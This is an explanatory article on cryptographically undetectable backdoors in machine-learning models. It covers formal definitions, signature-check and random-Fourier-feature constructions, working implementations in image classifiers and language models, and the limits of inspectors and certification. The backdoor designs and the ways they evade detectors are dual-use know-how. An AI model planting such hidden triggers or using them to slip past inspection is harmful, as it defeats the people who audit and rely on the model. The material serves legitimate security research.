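# Undetectable backdoors in machine-learning models: what cryptographic proofs say about certifying that a model is clean

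## What a planted backdoor is and what it means to call one undetectable

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a planted mechanism that lets anyone who holds a secret, called the *backdoor key*, change the model's output on inputs of their choice. A *trigger* is an input that activates the mechanism, or the change that turns an ordinary input into one that does. The model behaves normally on all other inputs. Backdoors matter because many organisations do not train their own models. They send their data to a company with the hardware and expertise, or download a finished model, and then have to decide whether to trust it. Since 2022 cryptographers have proved, for several kinds of model, that no feasible inspection of the finished model can determine whether it contains a backdoor.

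The usual illustration comes from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. A bank wants a classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. This one reads an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount, and answers "approve" or "refuse". The bank hires a provider, "Snoogle", to train it, and keeps back some labelled applications as a test set. The delivered model does well on them. But Snoogle has built it so that a slight change to any application, for instance in the last few digits of the requested amount, produces an approval. Snoogle can now sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank's test set does not help, because honest applications almost never carry the right pattern. (A real attack would need more room than two or three digits, since the pattern has to be long enough that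 nobody hits on it by accident.)

### Attacks and detectors before 2022

Researchers were planting backdoors in neural networks well before anyone proved anything about such backdoors. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) poisoned the training data by adding pictures of stop signs that bore a yellow square the size of a Post-it note and were labelled as speed-limit signs. The network scored 89.3% on ordinary traffic signs, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, and misread about 90% of the stop signs with the sticker. A customer who measured only accuracy on ordinary signs would have accepted it. A year later, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) published a detector in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. It runs all training examples with a given label through the trained network, records the list of numbers that a late layer computes for each, and finds the direction in which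 those lists vary most. Poisoned examples share a strong signal, so they lie far out along that direction. The detector deletes the most extreme examples, and the user retrains the network from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, 250 poisoned images were enough to make a network misclassify about 90% of test images with the trigger. Filtering and retraining brought the error rate on those images to within one percentage point of a clean network's. Tran and colleagues described this kind of signal as a property of "all known backdoor attacks".

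The description soon needed revising, because in the tests of *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) the same detector found no poisoned images for most of the pairs of classes tried. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, by Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), explains why attackers and defenders can keep outdoing each other. Without assumptions about the data, a trigger is just one more feature of the images, like a hat or a grassy background. Each defence must therefore assume something, such as that poisoned examples stand apart inside the network or that the trigger is small, and an attacker who knows the assumption can violate it. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a cat-and-mouse game. One of them, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, told Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* that it reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people built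 systems that worked but had no theory of why. TrojAI, a detection programme that the US intelligence community's research agency launched in 2019, closed with the report *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026). It found that statistical analysis of weights works best on small models and loses much of its power on large ones, and that a method built for images often fails on text. A detector's track record covers the attacks already tried on it, so it is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who has read its paper.

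### The formal definition

Goldwasser and colleagues replaced the contest with a definition, which has three algorithms in it.

*Train*, the honest procedure, draws labelled examples from a data distribution and returns a classifier *h* that outputs +1 or −1. Training uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights (the numerical parameters of the network), so two honest runs give different classifiers. *Train* therefore defines a distribution of models.

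*Backdoor* is the malicious procedure. It has the same access to data, and returns a classifier *h̃* together with a backdoor key *bk*.

*Activate* takes an input *x* and the key, and returns a new input *x′* = Activate(*x*; *bk*) that satisfies two conditions:

- ‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ γ, so the change is no larger than a fixed bound γ;
- *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*), so the answer flips.

The backdoor is undetectable if the models that come out of Backdoor are computationally indistinguishable from those that come out of Train. Take any inspector *A*, human or AI, as an algorithm that looks at a model and outputs 1 for "suspicious" and 0 otherwise. The definition demands that

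|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1]| ≤ negl(*n*)

for every *A* that runs in polynomial time. Here *n* is a security parameter, a size that the tamperer can raise to make detection harder, and negl(*n*) stands for a quantity that eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*¹⁰⁰ and every other inverse polynomial. The left-hand side is the inspector's *distinguishing advantage*. An inspector who flips a coin has advantage zero, and so does one who flags everything.

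The strength of the guarantee depends on what the inspector can see. With black-box access, the inspector can run the model on inputs and see the answers. With white-box access, the inspector gets the model's complete description, including every weight. In the version given in the lecture notes *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), the inspector also gets the training data. White-box undetectability is the stronger property because a white-box inspector can check anything a black-box inspector can (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026, *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*). Both terms describe the inspector's access here, but much of the security literature uses them for the attacker's access, which is a common source of confusion.

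Measuring accuracy on a test set is an efficient way to inspect a model, so an undetectably backdoored model must be about as accurate as an honestly trained one. Inputs that trigger the backdoor must therefore be vanishingly rare among ordinary inputs.

Every proof of this kind compares the backdoored models with a *clean reference distribution*, and the choice of distribution affects what the proof shows. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) use the output of Train, so the bank cannot tell the tampered model from one that its own specified recipe would have produced. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) uses a looser standard. Its reference models need not come from any real training run, as long as every sound detector would call them clean. The argument is that a sound detector must give the same verdict on two models that classify every input alike. That is fair for a detector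 that judges behaviour. But if honest training almost never produced weights like those of the reference models, an inspector could flag both the reference models and the backdoored ones, and would be right that somebody had interfered with the weights in both cases. The looser proof does not rule this out. It also rules out only a constant advantage, whereas the 2022 definition rules out every non-negligible advantage.

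Under computational indistinguishability, an inspector with unlimited time might still detect the backdoor. *Statistical closeness* limits even that inspector. It is measured by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference, over all possible tests, between the probability that a clean model passes and the probability that a backdoored one does. If the distance is 0.05, no test can produce a difference of more than five percentage points, however long it runs. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove such a bound for a class of deep networks. The bound requires no unproved assumption, but its value depends on the network's dimensions and may not be tiny for a given network.

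A backdoor is *non-replicable* if seeing it used gives almost no help in using it oneself. For example, a rival of Snoogle's that collected a thousand cleaned applications would still be unable to use the backdoor to clean another without Snoogle's help. Goldwasser and colleagues define the property by comparing two attackers who both have the model, one of whom can also ask for the activated version of any inputs it likes. The backdoor is non-replicable if this attacker is at most negligibly better than the other at producing a new pair of nearby inputs to which the model gives different answers. Copying an activated input it has received does not count. The comparison is necessary because the model may have weak spots unrelated to the backdoor, which either attacker might find. Non-replicability is separate from white-box undetectability, and neither construction in the 2022 paper comes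 with a proof of both. The construction based on digital signatures is non-replicable, but its proof of undetectability covers only black-box inspectors. The one based on random features is undetectable even to white-box inspectors, but it activates the backdoor by adding the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after can find the key by subtraction.

### Adversarial examples, hardness assumptions and obfuscation

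An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has chosen to make a model err, usually by slightly changing an ordinary input. Models without a planted backdoor have them too, and Vaikuntanathan and colleagues give a geometric reason. If inputs consist of *n* independent random bits and a classifier is wrong on only 1% of them, then for large *n* almost every input lies within roughly √*n* bit-flips of an error. For *n* = 10,000, that is on the order of a hundred flips. This makes adversarial examples plausible but doesn't prove them inevitable, because the argument doesn't cover every input and real data rarely consists of independent bits.

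A backdoor is more useful to its owner than natural adversarial examples are. It works on every input, and the change can be much smaller, about *n*^ε bits for any small positive ε the tamperer chooses. With *n* = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, that is about ten flips instead of a hundred. If the backdoor is non-replicable, outsiders also learn nothing useful from watching it work, whereas anybody with enough patience may find a natural adversarial example. Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors also affect whether robustness, the property of having no adversarial examples, can be certified. Suppose a training method produces only robust models. If that method admits an undetectable backdoor, then there are models in which *every* input has an adversarial example and which no efficient inspector can tell from the robust ones. So inspecting the finished model cannot certify robustness either,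 however good the training method was meant to be.

Bogdanov and colleagues study the opposite case, in which two very different inputs produce nearly the same output. A face-recognition system with this flaw might match a stranger to an authorised user. Their backdoor gives its owner such pairs, so it does not fit the pattern described above, in which a small change flips the answer, but an inspector faces the same question.

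Computational undetectability depends on a *hardness assumption*, an unproved but widely tested belief that some problem has no efficient algorithm. The proofs use a reduction, which shows that any efficient method for detecting the backdoor could be turned into an efficient algorithm for the hard problem. If the assumption holds, no such method exists. The black-box result assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Practically all cryptography makes the same assumption. The white-box result for random features assumes the hardness of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two grid points.

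Such beliefs can change, and some did in 2026. In July, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic primitive and were not expected to. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST. A few days earlier, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, described a new quantum algorithm for problems on *structured* lattices, whose running time grows far more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible. The same findings include no better attack on unstructured lattices and strengthen the theoretical case for relying on them. The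 random-feature backdoor relies on problems being hard on arbitrary lattices, which have no special structure, so the case for its assumption is now somewhat stronger. If that assumption had failed, backdoors planted earlier would also have lost their protection, because a bank that had kept its old model could have inspected it again with the new algorithm.

*Indistinguishability obfuscation* scrambles a program without changing what it computes, and guarantees that the scrambled versions of two equal-sized programs with the same behaviour cannot be told apart efficiently. For example, if one program computes (*a* + *b*)² and another computes *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*², no feasible analysis of the scrambled versions reveals which was which. A backdoor that black-box testing misses might also escape white-box inspection if the code around it is scrambled. Proving this takes a further idea, because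 the guarantee covers only programs that behave alike, and a backdoored model behaves differently from its clean original on triggers. Bogdanov and colleagues credit later work with such a proof for a class of neural networks and language models, but they object that the scrambling is far too slow for practical use and that the honest models in the comparison must themselves contain scrambled circuits, which no ordinary training run produces.

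### What a pass from a checker is worth

Suppose the bank checks models with an efficient algorithm that passes 95% of clean ones. By the definition of undetectability, its pass rate on undetectably backdoored models can differ from 95% only by the distinguishing advantage. If that advantage is negligible, the algorithm also passes practically 95% of the backdoored models.

Now let the bank start with a 10% suspicion that Snoogle tampered. By Bayes' rule, the probability of tampering after a pass is

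0.10 × *q* / (0.10 × *q* + 0.90 × 0.95),

where *q* is the pass rate for backdoored models. With *q* = 0.95 the result is exactly 10%. The bank has paid for an inspection and knows what it knew before. The table also shows what happens if the proof allows a gap of one or five percentage points and the checker exploits all of it.

| Largest gap the proof allows | Pass rate, backdoored models | Probability of tampering after a pass | After a refusal |
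|---|---|---|---|
| negligible | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 point | 94% | 9.9% | 11.8% |
| 5 points | 90% | 9.5% | 18.2% |

In any row, a pass is almost no evidence that a model is clean. A refusal can be some evidence of a backdoor when the gap is not negligible, and in principle it can be strong evidence. For example, a five-point gap could come from a test that never refuses a clean model and refuses 5% of backdoored ones. That test would miss most backdoors, but any model it refused would be backdoored. No feasible test can do this when the gap is negligible.

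A checker that never passes a backdoored model (*q* = 0) must also reject nearly all clean models from the same distribution, because its pass rates on clean and backdoored models can differ only by the allowed gap. With a gap of five percentage points, it could pass at most one clean model in twenty. Running many tools on the same model does not help either, because any feasible number of efficient tests, together with a rule for combining their results, is itself one efficient test.

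All of this applies to backdoors of the kind that a proof covers, and most tamperers may not use one. If the 10% suspicion is made up of 6% for a crude poisoning attack and 4% for an undetectable backdoor, and the checker catches every crude attack, a pass lowers the suspicion to about 4%. That reduction is worthwhile, but more checks of the same sort will not lower it further. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a planted backdoor. As a general rule, this goes further than their theorems, which prove black-box undetectability for any model but white-box undetectability only for two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer. The conclusion therefore holds for a bank that only tests the model's answers, but for a bank that reads the weights it depends on the kind of model.

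### Three claims a certificate could make

"This model is clean" can mean at least three things, and the proofs bear on them differently.

A certificate might state that nobody tampered with the model's training, meaning that the provider ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data with properly random numbers. If backdoored models are indistinguishable from the output of that procedure, the finished weights hold no usable evidence of whether this is true, and any evidence has to come from the training process itself. Tampering need not be hostile. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could use their construction as a built-in mark of ownership, because only the trainer can produce the secret that goes with the model.

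It might state that *no backdoor exists*, meaning that the model contains no hidden way of steering its answers. This is a claim about the model, and it can be false even when the first claim is true. Khaddaj and colleagues show that pasting a tennis ball into a photograph pushes a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, towards the answer "tennis ball", although nobody had altered the training data. Reese and colleagues also found such "natural trojans" and conclude that they make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one. Strictly speaking, these are not backdoors because nobody planted them. But an inspector who sees only the model cannot tell whether a trigger was planted, and an attacker who finds a natural one can use it just as well. The claim is even harder to define for the deep networks of Bogdanov and colleagues. Networks of that type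 without a planted backdoor already have pairs of very different inputs that produce nearly equal outputs, though no efficient algorithm can find these pairs. A backdoored network differs because somebody knows such a pair for every input, and that knowledge is not in the weights.

The weakest certificate would state only that the outputs the bank uses are as good as a clean model's. Undetectability doesn't rule this out, and it even helps with applications that no keyholder has touched. On those, an undetectably backdoored model must be as accurate as an honest one, or the difference would reveal the backdoor. The risk is in applications that a keyholder may have altered, and the bank can act on these without knowing whether a backdoor is present. If the trigger were in the last digits of the loan amount, rounding every request to the nearest thousand would destroy it and barely affect honest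 applicants. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, compared removing a backdoor without detecting it to using hand sanitiser, which cleans your hands whether or not you know they are dirty. Rounding works in this example only because the bank guessed correctly where the trigger was, and a provider who expected the rounding would have put it somewhere else.

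## Testing a model only by its answers

If the bank has only black-box access to Snoogle's model, it cannot find a well-made backdoor, whatever kind of model it bought. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this with a construction that leaves the classifier unchanged and runs a small check beside it. If the check finds a secret pattern in the input, it overrides the classifier's answer.

### A checksum that works like a password

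The simplest version uses a checksum. It divides the positions of an input's *d* numbers into *n* groups and records whether each group has an odd or even count of non-negative numbers. This gives *n* bits, which the check compares with *n* secret random bits that Snoogle chose in advance. If all the bits match, the model outputs the sign of one reserved number in the input. Otherwise it outputs the classifier's output.

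To activate the backdoor, Snoogle sets the sign of the reserved number to the answer it wants. Then, for each group whose count has the wrong parity, it flips the sign of one other number. This takes at most *n* + 1 sign changes and doesn't change the size of any number. Goldwasser and colleagues have in mind an *n* of about 2,048 and inputs much longer than *n*.

Any particular input passes the check with probability 2⁻ⁿ, because each of the *n* parities matches its secret bit half the time. Until a query passes, the model answers exactly as the original classifier would, so the bank learns only that its past queries were not triggers. After *q* queries, the bank's chance of having found a trigger is at most *q*/2ⁿ. This bound requires no hardness assumption, so it holds even if the bank has unlimited computing power, as long as the number of queries is limited.

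The checksum's weakness is that its owner cannot keep the backdoor exclusive. Anyone who reads the weights finds the secret bits and can use the backdoor. A large enough collection of activated inputs also reveals the bits, and someone who already knows how the positions are grouped needs only one such input. A customer who had paid for one cleaned application might be able to open a rival service.

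### What digital signatures add

A digital signature scheme lets people check signatures without giving them the ability to produce them. It consists of three algorithms. The first generates a pair of keys, a secret *signing key* and a public *verification key*. The second uses the signing key to compute a signature, which is a string of bits, for a given message. The third takes the verification key, a message and a claimed signature, and accepts or rejects the signature.

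The scheme is *strongly unforgeable* if an attacker who has the verification key and can request signatures on any messages almost always fails to produce a valid message-signature pair that it was not given. A second valid signature on an old message counts as such a pair.

Goldwasser and colleagues replace the checksum with a signature check. They divide the input into three parts (*w*, *y*, *σ*), where *w* is the ordinary content, *y* is a single bit and *σ* has room for a signature. With *h* as the original classifier and *vk* as the verification key, the backdoored model is

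- *h̃*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = (−1)^*y*, if *σ* is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*) under *vk*;
- *h̃*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = *h*(*w*, *y*, *σ*), otherwise.

The backdoor key is the signing key. Snoogle sets *y* to 0 for "approve" or 1 for "refuse", signs (*w*, *y*), and writes the signature into *σ*. If the signature is *n* bits long, at most *n* + 1 bits of the input change. In the loan example, *w* would hold the applicant's name, income and so on, and *σ* would occupy low-order digits that nobody looks at. Ed25519, a widely used scheme with compact signatures, needs 512 bits, which is more than those digits can hold in a short form, so the attack suits images and long texts better.

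The signature has to cover *y* as well as *w*. *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models* (van Harskamp, 2025) builds such a backdoor for a language model and includes the character that selects the output in the signed message. Otherwise, anyone could take an activated input, change that character, and get a new activated input with the opposite answer.

The theorem is that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. One-way functions are enough because cryptographers can build a strongly unforgeable signature scheme from any one-way function. The assumption is needed only for non-replicability, since the checksum backdoor is black-box undetectable without it.

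Nobody has published a proof that one-way functions exist. They can exist only if P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. No published proof settles whether P ≠ NP, although Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported speculation that AI has already gone further than the published work. If P = NP, every signature scheme would in principle be forgeable, but a tester who sees only answers would still miss the checksum.

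The failure of a single scheme is much less serious for the tamperer. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a way to recover signing keys for HAWK-256, a reduced test version of a candidate signature standard, in under four hours on a 96-core server. If Snoogle had used HAWK-256, anyone who read the verification key out of the weights could work out the signing key and use the backdoor. But the theorem requires only that one secure scheme exist, and Snoogle can choose which scheme to use. A bank that sees only the model's answers couldn't attempt this attack, because it doesn't have the verification key.

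### Why finding a difference would mean forging a signature

The proof of undetectability shows how to build a forger from any successful inspector. Suppose an inspector using only queries can tell the backdoored model from the original with advantage *ε*. The forger then works as follows.

1. It receives the verification key of the scheme it wants to break, without the signing key.
2. It trains an honest classifier and adds the signature check to it. This requires only the verification key.
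3. It runs the inspector on the resulting model and tests every query for a valid signature.
4. As soon as a query contains one, the forger outputs that message and signature.

The two models give the same answer to every query without a valid signature. The inspector can therefore behave differently on them only if it sends a validly signed query, which it must do with probability at least *ε*. The forger succeeds whenever this happens, so if forging is infeasible, *ε* must be negligible.

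The proof does not depend on keeping the verification key secret, so it holds even if the forger gives the inspector the complete weights. An inspector with this white-box access may be able to tell from the weights that something is wrong, but still cannot find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

Non-replicability follows in a similar way. A rival of Snoogle's might collect a thousand cleaned applications and then produce a new pair of nearby inputs with different answers. If the new activated input contains a valid signature, the rival has forged one, and the thousand examples were the signatures it was allowed to request. If it contains none, the rival has found a natural weak spot in the classifier and did not need Snoogle's examples, because it could have generated its own pair of keys, put its verification key into the model, made a thousand examples itself,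 and found the same weak spot.

### How far a century of queries gets

If each query has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of passing the backdoor's check, testing is very unlikely to find one that passes. At a million queries a second, the bank would make about 3 × 10¹⁵ queries in a century, or 2^51.5. The chance that at least one passes is about 2^51.5 / 2^128 = 2^−76.5, or roughly 1 in 10²³. Testing a billion times faster would raise that chance to only about 1 in 10¹⁴.

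Shorter checks are much easier to find by luck, as the average waiting times at a million random queries a second show.

| Length of the check | Average time until a query passes |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 13 days |
| 64 bits | 580,000 years |
| 128 bits | 10²⁵ years |

Each extra bit doubles the bank's work and requires Snoogle to make at most one more change to the input. The limit on Snoogle is how much of the input it can alter without anybody noticing.

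The model's answers don't show whether a search is getting closer to the trigger. An input that gets 127 of the 128 parities right produces the same answer as one that gets half of them right. This rules out the method behind many attacks on neural networks, which make a small change, check whether the model's confidence moves in the right direction, and continue from there. For the checksum, every input is equally unlikely to work as a first guess, and each failure rules out only one of the 2¹²⁸ possible secrets. With signatures, a search that did substantially better than random guessing would also be a way to forge signatures.

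Accuracy is far easier to measure because it is an average. About 9,600 labelled applications are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many possible applications there are. At about a million answers a second, the model can process them all in a hundredth of a second. If *N* random tests find no fault, the bank can conclude with 95% confidence that faults affect less than about 3/*N* of ordinary inputs. A century of testing at that speed without finding a fault would lower this limit to about 10⁻¹⁵, which is still far above the share of inputs that pass a 128-bit check, about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

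### What working versions achieved

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built the signature backdoor for image classification in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*. They used ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 (32×32 pixels) and ImageNet (scaled to 224×224 pixels). The attacker writes a short text and the image's true label into the lowest-order bits of certain pixels, signs this message, and hides the signature in other pixels. People cannot see the change. The model extracts the message and signature, and if the signature is valid, it swaps the score of its top-scoring class with that of another class.

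| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 92.26% | 80.11% |
| Backdoored model, signature in the wrong place | 92.29% | 80.11% |
| Backdoored model, valid signature | 0.80% | 1.03% |

Placing the signature even one pixel off was enough to stop the backdoor from activating. The signature scheme also had to fit the image. An Ed25519 signature takes up 512 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture. Dilithium2, designed to resist quantum computers, produces signatures of about 19,000 bits, which fit only into the ImageNet pictures. (NIST has since standardised Dilithium as ML-DSA, and the new quantum algorithm for structured lattices leaves that standard secure, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026).)

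These accuracies confirm that the construction works, but they do not test how well the backdoor is hidden. The evidence for that is the proof. The attack also assumes that the attacker's pixels reach the model unaltered. Rescaling or compressing a picture after the attacker has signed it would probably change the lowest-order bits.

The experiments showed that slow answers can be a sign of a backdoor. The theorem doesn't account for this because its definition of black-box access covers only the model's answers, whereas a real inspector can also time them. With Dilithium2 on ImageNet, Ngo and colleagues found that an activated input took up to 25.8 times as long as a clean ResNet-18 needed, mostly because extracting the hidden bits was slow. The model has to extract these bits from every image to check for a signature, so ordinary queries should be slower too, and a customer who knew the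 normal speed of a ResNet-18 would notice. The relative delay was smaller for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect faster extraction to reduce it.

A delay of that size is avoidable. Van Harskamp built and tested a backdoor in TinyBERT, a small language model that here judged whether two sentences mean the same, six months before Ngo and colleagues, who describe theirs as the first. The trigger was a 256-character signature at the end of the text, which a human reader would spot at once. The unmodified model took 0.49 seconds for a batch of sentence pairs and the backdoored one took 0.46. Checking for the signature cannot make a model faster, so the time it added was too small to measure. A second version, in which the check was made to resemble a neural network, took 3.24 seconds.

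### What the weights give away

The backdoor is no longer guaranteed to be undetectable once the bank can read the weights. As Vaikuntanathan and colleagues note, an inspector can then look at the verification circuit directly. Removing the circuit restores the original classifier exactly, and overwriting the input positions it reads also disables the backdoor. The inspector still cannot activate the backdoor, because the circuit contains only the verification key.

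The circuit can look like part of the network. Goldwasser and colleagues describe one built from four network layers. In the signature scheme they use, a valid signature is a string of zeros and ones that solves a set of equations modulo a number *q*. The first layer multiplies every message bit by every signature bit. The second adds up these products with fixed weights and applies a sine function, whose output is close to zero exactly when an equation nearly holds. The third converts each result into a pass or a fail, and the fourth checks that every equation passed. Adding the circuit doesn't make a network deeper if it already has four or more layers. Goldwasser and colleagues have no proof that an inspector would overlook such a circuit, and a layer of sine functions would stand out in most image classifiers. Later researchers therefore turned to obfuscation to scramble the check.

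In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) constructed language-model backdoors that a defender cannot trigger even with full white-box access. An inspector of a large language model might therefore have to work out what a backdoor does without ever seeing it operate. This is easier in the loan model, where the effect of a valid signature is easy to read from the circuit.

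A signature check in the weights is strong evidence that somebody added it, but the purpose may be legitimate. Ngo and colleagues used almost the same design to protect a model's owner. In their watermark, the owner signs 100 images and assigns them deliberately wrong labels. Both models they tested gave those labels every time the signatures were valid. Without valid signatures, the CIFAR-10 model gave them for 14% of the images and the ImageNet model for none. Further training of the classifier leaves the check intact, which helps an owner but would be a problem for a bank. They also built a version that gives useless answers to anyone without a key, and another that labels the test images differently in each customer's copy so that the owner can trace a leak.

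## Inspecting the weights of a network built on random features

An inspector who reads the weights can find an added signature check, but the second construction that Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2022 adds no such part. Snoogle runs the training method that the bank specified, on the bank's own data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. If certain lattice problems are hard to solve, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the finished network from an honestly trained one, even given every weight and the training data.

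### How a random-feature network classifies

Rahimi and Recht proposed *random Fourier features* in 2007 as a cheap way to learn curved boundaries between classes. The network has one hidden layer of *m* units. Unit *i* holds a list of weights *g*ᵢ, as long as the input, and a phase *b*ᵢ. It computes

φᵢ(*x*) = cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)),

where ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. The number inside the inner brackets works like a count of turns of a clock hand. The cosine depends only on where the hand stops, so whole turns make no difference.

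The training program draws every entry of *g*ᵢ from the standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and *b*ᵢ uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then leaves them fixed. It learns only the output weights, one *w*ᵢ per unit. The network's score is the sum of all *w*ᵢφᵢ(*x*), and its sign is the answer, for example plus for "approve" and minus for "refuse".

Random weights are useful here because they give nearby inputs similar cosines, and this similarity disappears as the inputs get farther apart. The correlation between the features of two inputs at distance δ is exp(−2π²δ²).

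| Distance between two inputs | Correlation of their features |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.000000003 |

The output layer can therefore judge a new applicant by the training examples that lie close by.

### Shifting every cosine by half a turn

Adding half a turn to an angle reverses the sign of its cosine. An example network has three units whose phases on some application are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.85 of a turn, and whose output weights are 1, −0.5 and 2.

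| Phase before | Cosine | Phase after half a turn | Cosine | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.60 | −0.81 | 1 |
| 0.30 | −0.31 | 0.80 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.35 | −0.59 | 2 |

The score before the shift is 0.81 + 0.15 + 1.18, or about 2.14. The shift reverses the sign of every term, so the score becomes about −2.14. This reversal happens for any output weights, so Snoogle doesn't need to tamper with their training.

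Snoogle needs a single secret list of numbers, the backdoor key *bk*, that shifts the phase of every unit by about half a turn when added to an input. Adding *bk* changes the phase of unit *i* by ⟨*g*ᵢ, *bk*⟩, so this product must be close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 7.5 or −3.5, for every unit. Snoogle chooses the key first and then picks weights to suit it. The simplest way is to draw ordinary Gaussian weight vectors and discard those whose product with the key is too far from a half-integer. With a tolerance of a tenth of a turn, Snoogle keeps about one vector in five.

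The shift can be approximate. An error of 0.02 of a turn changes each cosine by at most 0.13. In the example, that changes the score by at most 0.44, which is far too little to undo the flip. But the theorem assumes that honest scores are not extremely close to zero.

This backdoor can only reverse an answer, whereas the signature backdoor lets its owner choose one. If the key is added to an application the bank would have approved, the bank refuses it. Adding the key twice restores the original answer, because the angle in each random feature has then moved by a whole number of turns.

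### Why the weights pass for ordinary Gaussian numbers

Every remaining weight vector was drawn from a Gaussian, so none looks odd by itself. The missing vectors reveal the tampering. Along the direction of the key, the remaining vectors form thin layers with gaps between them, while along most other directions they follow a smooth bell curve. Researchers call this distribution *Gaussian pancakes*. If the key has length γ, the layers are 1/γ apart. For a key with 100 entries and length 20, the spacing is 0.05, so about 40 layers lie within one standard deviation of the centre. An inspector who knew the key's direction would see the gaps at once.

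The belief that finding the direction is hard rests on *Learning With Errors* (LWE), a problem Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Someone picks a secret list *s* of whole numbers and publishes many pairs (*a*, ⟨*a*, *s*⟩ + *e* mod *q*), where *a* is random, *e* is a small random error, and "mod *q*" means the remainder after division by *q*. With *q* = 17, *s* = (3, 5) and *a* = (4, 9), the product ⟨*a*, *s*⟩ is 4·3 + 9·5 = 57, the remainder is 6, and an error of 1 turns it into 7. The task is to find *s*, or just to tell such pairs from random ones. School algebra would solve this if there were no errors, but each step of the algebra adds errors together until they are too large for the answer to be recovered.

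Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, replaced the whole numbers with real ones. A sample of *continuous LWE* (CLWE) is a pair (*y*, *z*) with

*z* = γ⟨*y*, *s*⟩ + *e* mod 1,

where *y* is a standard Gaussian vector with *d* entries, *s* is a secret direction of length 1, and *e* is Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation β. The problem is to tell these pairs from pairs in which *z* is simply a random number between 0 and 1. Keeping only the vectors *y* whose *z* lies near ½ gives the layered weights that Snoogle needs, with γ*s* as the key.

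Bruna and colleagues proved that a fast method for solving CLWE would yield a fast quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems, one that works on every lattice and not just typical ones. The proof requires γ to be at least 2√*d*, which sets a minimum length for the key. Two years later, *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) gave a direct reduction from LWE that does not involve quantum computers. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) lists other uses of CLWE's hardness, including new public-key encryption schemes and several impossibility results in learning theory.

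An efficient inspector for these networks would break CLWE in three steps.

1. Take a batch of vectors that are either all Gaussian or all layered.
2. Use them as hidden weights and train the output layer as usual. Gaussian vectors produce an honest network, and layered ones produce a backdoored network.
3. Run the inspector. Its verdict reveals which kind of vectors the batch contained.

None of these steps uses the key, and they work for any data and any method of training the output layer. They also apply if a bank continues training all the layers itself. This extra training makes the backdoored network no easier to distinguish from an honest network that received the same training. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor would still work afterward.

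Spectral detectors, such as the one by Tran and colleagues, fail here because they look for unusually large variance, which the fine, regular gaps barely affect. Even for a key with only ten entries, the variance along the key's direction differs from that of honest weights by less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. Averages of other simple quantities are just as uninformative. Before anyone had cryptographic evidence, researchers had proved that the large class of methods that use only such averages cannot solve closely related problems efficiently. An inspector with unlimited time could still identify the direction from a moderate number of layered vectors by trying all directions one by one.

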